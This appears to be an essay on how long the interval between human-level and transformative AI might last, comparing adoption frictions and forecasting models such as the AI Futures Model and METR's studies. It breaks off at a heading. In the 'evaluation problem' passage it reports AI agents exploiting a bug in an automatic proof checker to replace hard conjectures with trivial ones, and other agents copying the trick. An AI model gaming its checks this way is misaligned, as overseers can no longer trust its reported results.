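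Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little by electrifying existing factories. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Nobody could have worked this out in advance, so many industries had to experiment.

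Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest change where mistakes are dangerous. They examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. A more complicated system can fail in ways its developers do not notice. The health software company Epic sold a tool for detecting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already begun to treat.

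Self-driving cars show how safety requirements slow learning. AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Cars improved through a similar loop of practice and better software, but over more than two decades, because each round of testing had to be safe enough for public roads. Regulators can withdraw permission after a failure, as they did with the self-driving company Cruise. Liability also gives companies good reason to move slowly, since they may have to pay for accidents.

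People in organisations also know many things that nobody has written down. An AI system might need to learn separately how each hospital or factory really works, and privacy rules may stop it from sharing what it learns. Some knowledge requires experiments on people, from drug tests to changes in economic policy. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies should not allow AI developers to expand such experiments rapidly.

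In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they explain why self-improving AI would not change their forecast. Even if an AI system can improve its own design, limits outside the system remain. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the delay in replacing it causes obvious problems.

Their case is strongest for institutions like that one, because a safety agency needs permission to replace its old computers, however intelligent the new ones are. Their case is weaker for businesses with competitors, where a new company can often take customers from an old one that refuses to change. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people with ordinary software to remain about as good as AI at forecasting elections. That prediction already looks doubtful if Alexander is right that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters.

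### Is AI spreading faster than electricity did?

In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text or images. It had been on the mass market for less than two years, whereas personal computers had reached only 20% after three. But Narayanan and Kapoor note that most people used it rarely. It took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours, and may have raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points.

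The $100 billion in annual revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that use has grown since then. David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimate that AI prices have also fallen thirteenfold a year, faster than those of any other transformative technology. At that rate, AI that costs a hundred times as much as the worker it could replace would be as cheap as the worker in less than two years. High prices are therefore unlikely to delay adoption for decades.

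Some signs point to a wider economic effect. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted in Slashdot's *Where's The Evidence That AI Increases Productivity?*, estimates that American productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, up from an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade. At the higher rate, productivity would double in 26 years instead of 50. Growth of 2.7% is still far from an industrial revolution, though, and one good year could have many causes.

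Companies report much less. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three. Executives may not notice small gains by individual employees, but they would be unlikely to miss a transformation.

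AI companies have changed much faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and these companies employ people who know AI unusually well. Still, an organisation that wants to reorganise much of its work around AI can evidently do so in months.

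None of these figures describes the adoption of human-level AI. Today's systems need people to divide up the work, provide missing information and check the results. Businesses have to redesign jobs around these systems, much as factory owners had to redesign buildings around electric motors. Human-level AI would need much less of this help, so an employer could give it an existing job with far fewer changes.

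It could also do much of the work of adoption. It could study how an office operates, write software to connect old systems, prepare applications to regulators and train the staff. OpenAI already sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use AI. Those engineers are scarce, but an AI system that could do their job could be copied many times. If adopting AI took as much work as adopting electricity, and AI could do three-quarters of that work almost instantly, adoption would take 10 years instead of 40.

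New companies might not need to persuade anyone to change. Genewein and colleagues imagine fully automated corporations, as well as an AI chief executive that could talk to every employee directly and would need fewer layers of managers. A company that started with 0.1% of its market and doubled its sales every year would supply the whole market within ten years. In many markets, licences, customers' loyalty to existing firms and the need for physical equipment would be obstacles. Even so, AI that can found companies could bypass reluctant managers in a way that electricity could not.

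The slowest part would probably be decisions that people insist on making themselves. A city council may want two years to approve a power line even if AI prepares every document in an afternoon. Patients may prefer human doctors. Genewein and colleagues also expect accidents to make voters and regulators more cautious, so faster adoption in one year could lead to slower adoption in the next.

### The frictions on DeepMind's list

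Genewein and colleagues describe four paths from human-level AI to superintelligence: more computing power and larger models, new kinds of algorithms, large groups of AI systems working together, and AI that improves its successors. An obstacle on one path would not necessarily block the others. For example, if no single system could get past human level, a million human-level systems might still accomplish more than any group of people.

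They list seven possible frictions and leave open how large each one is. It is fairly easy to understand how three of them could delay progress: running out of data, running short of money and resources, and a deliberate slowdown. The other four depend more on the nature of AI research.

**The limits of neural networks.** Today's approach may be unable to produce human-level AI without major changes, such as models that keep learning after training. On the main reading of the question, somebody has solved that problem by the time the interval starts, but the approach could still stop improving just above human level. Searching for a replacement could take months or decades, and we can't judge which from past experience.

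The interval could last decades if research keeps getting harder. The research effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold over four decades. Genewein and colleagues reply that with effective compute growing tenfold a year, a company could run eighteen times as many AI researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. This is a good answer for the thinking part of research, but not for experiments that get larger and more expensive.

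**The abstraction barrier.** AI systems learn mostly from concepts that people have formed. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton could work out general relativity. If AI had to form new concepts from raw observations and test them in the physical world, it might advance only as fast as experimental science. AI can already go well beyond existing results in mathematics, where a computer can check each step. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI-built proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, but this is weaker evidence that AI can discover new concepts in physics. But existing concepts may be enough for a transformation, since much of the world still lacks technology that engineers already understand.

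**The evaluation problem.** Training needs a way to tell better answers from worse ones, which gets harder once no person can judge them. AI systems also find ways to cheat. In one experiment, AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Poor evaluation could delay superintelligence by making training unreliable, and could delay transformation by giving hospitals and regulators good reason not to trust the results.

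The table gives rough sizes for these delays and for two others that matter for transformation but that DeepMind does not list separately. The figures in years come from the calculations above, and the other entries are guesses.

| Friction | What it would delay | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Training data runs out | Superintelligence | 1 or 2 years if AI can make good data |
| Investment in computing stops growing | Both | About 8 years for a thousandfold gain in software |
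| Neural networks reach a limit | Superintelligence | Months to decades |
| Research gets harder | Superintelligence | About 1 year for each eighteenfold rise in the thinking required |
| Abstraction barrier | Mainly superintelligence | Possibly decades |
| Evaluation problem | Both | Little in mathematics, perhaps years in medicine |
| Deliberate slowdown | Both | As long as governments or companies maintain it |
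| Physical experiments and construction | Mainly transformation | 4 to 30 years |
| Regulation and organisational change | Transformation | 10 to 40 years |

Many of these delays would overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total. One company can redesign its offices while another builds robots and a third waits for a drug trial. Transformation also doesn't require superintelligence. If AI stayed at human level for thirty years but became cheap enough for every business to employ thousands of copies, the world could change as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution. The interval is much more likely to last several decades if the delay comes from laboratories, factories and institutions than if it comes from AI research alone.

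## What do current forecasting models say?

The leading models forecast how AI research would speed up as AI did more of the work. They mostly leave out the laboratories, factories and institutions that could delay a transformation for decades. In November 2026, the most detailed model's forecasters concluded that AI would probably become able to do all AI research during 2027. No model yet estimates how long preparation for transformative AI would take, because each one stops when AI reaches some level of ability.

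### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy uses a model based on computing power to estimate that three years would pass between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. It assumes that people could have trained AGI with 2020 algorithms given enough computing power, probably vastly more than anyone had. In the model, better algorithms reduce the computing power needed each year, while companies can afford more of it. AGI becomes possible once they can afford as much as they need.

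Bio Anchors, an earlier model, assumed that hardware and algorithms would improve at steady rates. The newer model in Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* makes both depend on how much money goes into research. In this model, AI also does part of that research before it can do all of it. The length of the transition then depends mostly on how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do a fifth of them.

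With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Hardware and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. The AI Futures Project finds that updating only the model's inputs moves the prediction to the late 2020s or early 2030s, roughly ten years earlier.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, has three stages, starting with AI that helps programmers and ending with superintelligence.

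**Automating coding.** The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff while using no more than 5% of the company's computing power. To estimate when this will happen, the modellers started from the time horizons estimated by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take humans. The modellers extended the trend in time horizons until it reached a length they thought would be enough for an Automated Coder.

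They then made three adjustments. Computing power and staff may grow more slowly in future, which would slow the trend. AI's help with research would speed it up. Each doubling of the time horizon may also take less time than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite horizon.

Nobody knows how strong that last effect is. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 note by Thomas Kwa, points out that changing this one setting can move the forecast date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. It is also unclear how long a horizon is long enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, wondered whether it was a month or a hundred years.

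**Automating research judgement.** Faster coding lets a company set up experiments sooner, but somebody still has to decide which ones to run. The AI Futures Project uses the term "research taste" for the skill of choosing a direction, picking experiments and learning the right lesson from the results. When computing power is scarce, this skill matters more than fast programming.

This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose judgement matches that of the company's best human researcher. How long it takes depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's judgement already is when coding is automated, and how quickly that judgement improves.

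**Improvement without people.** In the last stage, AI does all the research and keeps improving itself. Better judgement speeds up research, but ideas get harder to find, as in the runaway-growth equation. The modellers compare the two effects with a ratio, *b*, which is the time each doubling of research speed takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. Ten doublings would make research about a thousand times as fast, and the table shows how long they would take if the first took two months.

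| *b* | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.5 months |
| 1 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 4.3 years |

With the median settings of Eli Lifland, another of the modellers, *b* was 1.2 when only research judgement improved, so judgement alone did not produce runaway growth in the central case. But successive doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% *b* was below 0.7, roughly the value behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Progress is faster in the full model than the table suggests because the model also includes growing computing power and some further gains from better coding.

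The value of *b* depends heavily on how quickly AI's judgement improves. The modellers estimated this from how fast AI had moved through the range of human ability on other measures. That was probably the best evidence available in 2025, but progress on easily measured skills may be a poor guide to progress in judgement, which is mostly about knowing what is worth measuring.

### The December 2025 results

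With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance within three. In the other 57% of simulations, the transition took longer or had not happened when the simulation ended. Some of these transitions stalled until more computing power became available.

Lifland's own forecast was faster than the model's, at 30% within one year and 60% within three. The model left out AI that helps design and build chips, and AI that automates the rest of the economy. A company with almost unlimited AI labour could also switch to research that needs fewer experiments. These are sensible reasons, but they move the median a long way, from more than three years to between one and three, and Lifland chose the size of the adjustment by judgement. Kokotajlo also trusted the model less on the speed of the transition than on the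 dates.

In the model, the transition tends to be faster when coding is automated earlier. Of the simulations in which coding was automated in 2027, 35% had a *b* lower than the value underlying *AI 2027*, about twice the share among all simulations. This is partly because some settings speed up research both before and after coding is automated. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the link was real, because if coding isn't automated until 2040, companies will by then own enormous amounts of computing power, which might make the transition very fast.

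### The 2026 revisions

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons were doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon he required from three years to one.

In August, the AI Futures Project added the time it takes to retrain AI systems to its forecasting model. Earlier versions had let a discovery improve the AI researchers immediately, which made some transitions too fast. The correction made very fast transitions less likely, much as generation times do in Ord's analysis.

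The forecasts also now assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. The team's notes had implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention, but some of the forecasters had assumed there wouldn't be any. The change makes the forecasts clearer, but a reader who wants to know when something will actually happen now has to allow for deliberate delay. If a treaty halted AI development next year, that wouldn't make the forecasts wrong.

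The forecasters also stopped relying mainly on time horizons and now prefer to extend the trend in coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that uplift *minus one* doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months. The Automated Coder would therefore arrive around May 2028.

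The weak point in this calculation is the figure for present uplift. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in one survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If the true figure were 1.04, the same calculation would require almost nine doublings, and the date would move to the spring of 2030.

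A third method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results first. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for every method, and they admit they may have leaned unconsciously towards answers they already believed.

The August post shows its forecasts in charts, but a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's site copies out some of Kokotajlo's figures for the uplift method:

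| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | November 2026 | October 2027 | May 2031 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | April 2027 | November 2028 | September 2036 |

The median for the Automated Coder is earlier here than in the simple calculation, partly because doublings in the full model speed up as AI gets closer to automating everything. Kokotajlo's overall median for AI that matches top experts at almost everything was a month earlier than his median for AI that can do all AI research. This is odd, since AI research is one of the things that top experts do. The milestones' different limits on computing power may explain the order, but a one-month gap means very little.

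Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, adjusted for factors the model omits. He capped three-quarters of his simulated transitions at two, five or ten years to allow for AI that speeds up chip production. He also set a six-month minimum for a quarter of them, in case AI research contains slow steps that nobody has thought to model. His transitions run from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts, so they end at an earlier milestone than Lifland's.

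### METR's visit to Anthropic

In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected to see little new evidence within a year about the speed of the transition. In November 2026, METR published some indirect evidence in a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 times or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

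Scores on the main measurement, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index had scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the recent rise look too steep.

Outsiders can't settle this question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it says much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

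The AI Futures forecasters changed their minds within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about the same result, since 2^0.8 is 1.74.) In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the team's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. The update put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure, although in August the team had estimated that overall progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

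All the forecasters now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Their chances for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
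| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them depend on recent data from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic had an unusually good year, or if its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates are too early.

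The February date needs the most caution. The forecasters ran their existing model and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's August simulations would have met that condition, so the result depends on unusual combinations of settings. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later. If the model's predictions were off because it misrepresents how AI helps research, selecting the simulations that happen to match one number won't fix the error. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and came to no firm conclusion.

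### Is the November update too fast?

Other forecasters also reacted strongly to the study. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the study. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stresses that METR had seen no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

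Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later questioned how people were using them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the study covers only AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence usually accept that AI may automate AI research, but they doubt that such an AI would quickly become as good as the best surgeons, lawyers or generals, because it would need data from those fields that it can't produce by thinking. METR's study contains no evidence on how quickly an AI would reach that level in other fields.

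This objection is right, and it matters a lot for the interval. The AI Futures Model treats the step from AI researcher to all-round expert as more of the same kind of progress, and its developers describe their conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. A forecaster might give a 75% chance that AI can do all AI research before 2028, and a 50% chance that it matches top experts at everything by then. This implies that if the first happens before 2028, there is a two-thirds chance that the second does too. METR's finding supports raising the 75% but gives little reason to raise the two-thirds.

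Tadepalli also thinks that extra computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. METR found that the computing power used to train models explained little of it, but a company can double its experiments without training a larger model. If so, less of the speed-up would come from AI, and more would depend on buying chips.

The February 2027 date also assumes that AI is already good at choosing research. In the typical simulation behind it, AI had the judgement of a median researcher in September 2026. The AI Futures Project cites some support for this from preliminary results by P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research judgement on tasks with checkable answers. But the models that Epoch AI tried on its own work did worse when a task called for judgement. AI may well have good judgement when a result can quickly prove it wrong, but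 much worse judgement when it has to decide for itself what would count as a result.

In August, P-Zero's work also led Lifland to assume that AI's judgement would improve slightly faster than he had thought. This change is reasonable for problems of the same kind, but results on checkable tasks can't show how well later systems will handle open-ended research.

### Two simpler models

Kwa wrote METR's February 2026 model because the AI Futures Model seemed too complicated. It has 8 settings instead of 33. The main equation gives the speed at which software efficiency, *S*, improves:

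dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

*L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is computing power, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so if AI can do 99% of all tasks, each remaining task gets a hundred times as much human labour as it would without AI. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and computing, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find.

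Kwa's ranges imply that α lies between about 0.1 and 0.35, so automating 99% of tasks, which multiplies labour by a hundred, makes research only 1.6 to 5 times as fast as it would be with no automation. In this model, growth in computing power affects research output more than automation does.

The share *f* follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Going from 50% to 73% of tasks takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, and going from 50% to 99% takes between about a thousand and 240 million times as much. These ranges are wide because nobody has measured the steepness of the curve well. Kwa assumed that effective compute was growing about thirteenfold a year at the start of 2026. At that rate, going from 50% to 99% would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. Across all the settings, the median date for 99% automation was 2032.

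Kwa made several cautious assumptions. For example, AI never automates the last fraction of a percent, and the model has no separate allowance for superhuman research judgement. Even so, most simulations produced 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. This shows that the broad conclusion of the AI Futures Model doesn't depend on its 33 settings. But Kwa intended the simulations to forecast when AI research becomes automated, not how fast AI improves afterwards.

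Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider what happens after AI can do all AI research, assuming constant computing power. They estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements would then squeeze more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would squeeze in more than ten.

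The AI Futures Project criticises Davidson and Houlden for treating every improvement as an increase in the number of AI workers, when better judgement may matter more. Davidson and Houlden's approach has the advantage that researchers have measured software efficiency for years but have barely begun to measure research judgement.

### Why the numbers differ

| Forecast | Start | End | Assumption that matters most | Result |
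|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do all of them | How much more effective compute the second takes | Median of 3 years |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last | About 1 year |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Each doubling takes about 1.2 times as long if only judgement improves | 26% within 1 year, 43% within 3 |
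| Lifland's adjusted forecast | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | AI also speeds up the production of chips | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | AI can do all AI research | A fixed amount of progress | Computing power stays constant | About 60% for 3 years' progress in under 1 |
| METR, February 2026 | January 2026 | AI can do 99% of AI research | AI never does 100% | 2032 |

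The three forecasts that run from automated coding to superintelligence disagree mainly because they make different assumptions. The AI Futures Model is usually slower than the older *AI 2027* forecast because it assumes that AI's judgement improves more slowly. It still gives a 38% chance of a transition at least as fast as the median in *AI 2027*. Coincidentally, 38% of simulations also had accelerating doublings. Allowing for faster chip production adds 17 percentage points to the chance of finishing within three years, but only 4 to the chance of finishing within one, presumably because factories take time to build.

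Davidson's three-year estimate differs from these forecasts mostly in what it measures. Its period starts earlier, when AI can do only a fifth of cognitive work, and ends earlier, at AGI. METR's result is a date, not a duration. Because of these differences, ranking the six results by speed would show very little about who disagrees with whom.

### From superintelligence to a changed world

The AI Futures Model includes a milestone close to, but somewhat above, human-level AI as defined here. Its Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The step from there to superintelligence is only the last part of the transition Lifland timed, so it would be shorter than his figures, and its endpoint is still an AI capability.

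In the *AI 2027* scenario, as Eli Lifland describes it in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026), AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, and an industrial explosion follows in 2028, with robots building more robots. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI is effectively running everything by 2030. Since the scenario's AI passes human level in 2027, the interval between human-level and transformative AI is roughly one to three years.

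A scenario is weaker evidence than a model, because its writers have to choose one path. Lifland says they tried to get the most important points right and had to fill in many details that were individually unlikely. They also mostly kept the timing from their draft, since making the transition twice as slow would have meant rewriting much of the story. Lifland and Kokotajlo later calculated that if events continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the passage from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Applying the same slowdown to the industrial part would be less convincing, because the progress they graded was mostly in software, investment and computing power, which is little evidence of how fast robots can build factories.

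The AI Futures Project also mentions extrapolating AI companies' revenue, a crude method that does measure an effect on the world. At the end of 2025, the leading companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing about fourfold annually. If that growth continued, they would take in $100 trillion a year by the end of 2031, which is most of what the world economy now produces. Every fast-growing industry so far has levelled off long before that point. Even so, checking company accounts each year could show whether the economy was changing as fast as the models of AI research imply, without anyone having to agree on what counts as superintelligence.

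## How much of the interval could be used to get ready?

Forecasts like the AI Futures Project's assume that nobody slows AI down on purpose, and they estimate only how long each step would last. How much people could get done in that time depends on how much of the work they could divide among many workers. Governments and companies could also lengthen the interval, and by late 2026 some leaders and staff of the AI companies were asking for ways to do it.

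### Bostrom's three speeds

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three speeds at which AI might go from human level to superintelligence. A slow transition would take decades or centuries. Politicians could try one policy after another, universities could train new kinds of experts, and citizens could campaign for laws. A moderate transition would take months or years. People would have some chance to respond, but not enough time to test many approaches or build new institutions, so they would have to rely mostly on existing ones. A fast transition would take minutes, hours or days. Bostrom thought people might not notice it before it was over, so the outcome would depend on preparations they had already made.

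Most current forecasts of this step are moderate by his standard. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes one of the shortest, in which AI that matches top experts at nearly everything becomes superintelligent two months later. A transition of a few hours is hard to reconcile with Ord's findings about generation times, at least while each large improvement requires training a new model. But "moderate" covers both two months and five years, and a legislature could pass a carefully drafted law in five years but not in two months.

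Bostrom's transitions end at superintelligence, but Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, prefers to measure speed by what happens in the physical world. For example, if AI could do all the thinking behind batteries, robots and new materials from 2028, the speed would be how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields made in each calendar year. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI soon but think it will change the physical world slowly.

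### Work that extra workers can't speed up

Some preparation is easy to divide. If a company has to check a million lines of code for security flaws, a thousand workers can take a thousand lines each. Other work has to happen in order. Doctors have to run a trial before they can read its results, and a country that has just signed a treaty may want to watch its rival keep it for a while before signing another.

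Suppose a government wants hospitals to be able to rely on a new AI system. Checking the software and writing the documents take 100 worker-years, which any number of workers can share. An 18-month trial follows, then a year in the legislature, then six months in which doctors learn to use the system and decide whether they trust it. Those steps take three years in total however many people work on them, so with *N* workers the whole programme takes 100/N + 3 years.

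| Workers | Work that can be divided | Whole programme |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 years | 23 years |
| 100 | 1 year | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 5 weeks | 3.1 years |
| 1,000,000 | Less than an hour | 3 years |

A thousand AI workers practically remove the first constraint and leave the second untouched. The next 999,000 save five weeks.

If the interval lasts one year and the government starts the programme on the first day, the government finishes about two years late. A hundred people could have finished on time without any AI workers if they had started three years before human-level AI arrived. An interval of 8 to 16 years, the rough range from the surveys, would leave time for this programme and one to four more like it, each building on the results of the last.

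AI would shorten some of the sequential steps too. Forethought suggests that AI negotiators could examine both sides' secrets, report only the agreed deal and forget the rest, which might replace years of cautious diplomacy. But both sides would have to trust the negotiators first. An AI adviser could earn trust by making accurate forecasts, but a one-year forecast takes a year to check. If companies replace their models every few months, each new model starts without a track record of its own.

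People may be the hardest thing to speed up. Forethought's paper describes a scenario in which the inventions and events of the past hundred years happen in ten. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier. If technology speeds up tenfold and people don't, the effect is the same as if technology kept its old pace and everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

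Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar point about governments in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

### Prepare now or wait?

In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argued for waiting because people will know more about the problem later and resources saved now will go further then. He also thought that useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs. To show how early preparation can look in hindsight, he imagined asking people in the year 1000 to found a field for studying nuclear war, when they would have had no idea what to study.

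Hanson allowed one exception, a single jump from weak to overwhelming AI. People could influence such an AI only before the jump, and since nobody could predict the date, they would have to start at once. An average wait of two centuries would mean a half-percent chance of the jump each year, which he agreed was high enough to act on.

But Hanson thought such a jump unlikely, because most innovation consists of many small improvements. Locomotives, for example, have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800. If AI progresses in the same way and researchers are only halfway there, they are very unlikely to finish in the next five years, and the problems will become visible before it is too late. Hanson also feared that early alarms would lead the public to ignore later ones. He thought a dozen people might be enough for the time being to keep asking whether the time had come.

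In their Forethought paper, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue for starting early. They accept that superintelligent AI with the right goals could solve some of the problems that AI creates, so people can leave part of the work to it. But some problems will come before such AI does, and some solutions are possible only if people begin early. For example, countries may agree to share power or the resources of space while none of them knows which will be ahead, but once one country is ahead, it has much less reason to sign.

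MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to start now on work such as spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, removing rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use AI, and working out what legal rights digital beings should have. Nearly all of this work is slow and sequential, so having a thousand AI workers would not speed it up much, which is a good reason not to wait for them.

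Hanson replied to people who want to build up a field early that the time it takes to build should roughly match the time left until somebody needs it. MacAskill and Moorhouse could accept this sensible rule. Starting now on a field that takes ten years to build would be far too early if AI is two centuries away and far too late if it is three years away, so the two sides disagree mostly about how much time is left.

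They also disagree about how much warning people will get. Ord points out that self-improving AI could make larger jumps from one release to the next. Society would then lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems, and Hanson's warning signs would have to come from that harm. Ord also expects self-improvement to speed up the building of powerful AI more than it speeds up safety research, deliberation inside companies or the public's understanding.

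Hanson is right about the work that people can divide, though. If the price of AI labour falls tenfold a year, as Forethought estimates, then in two years 100 worker-years will cost what one costs now. Paying people to do all of that work today would be wasteful. A sensible plan would be to start the trials, laws and treaties early and leave much of the checking and drafting for later.

Events since 2019 have made Hanson's timeline look less likely. He thought AI was at least a century away, and he said he would be very surprised if anyone with broad experience of AI thought it was almost there. In July 2026 Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, wrote that the leading laboratories were very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure. Zhao has reasons to be enthusiastic because he works at an AI company, but Hanson had named experienced researchers as the most reliable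 source.

His other predictions have been more accurate. Progress came through a long series of models rather than one jump, though it wasn't slow. Researchers now have concrete designs to work on, and outside evaluators can test actual systems instead of reasoning about imaginary ones. There have also been warning signs, including METR's finding that models at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before.

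The warnings may not have come early enough. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows down. Jurkovic thinks avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or a sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months, unless the leading company learns to make such AI safe during the transition. He adds that most people working on AI safety policy have plans that are unlikely to produce results that soon. If he is roughly right, Hanson's rule implies that any preparation that needs three years of sequential work should have started already.

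### A request for brakes

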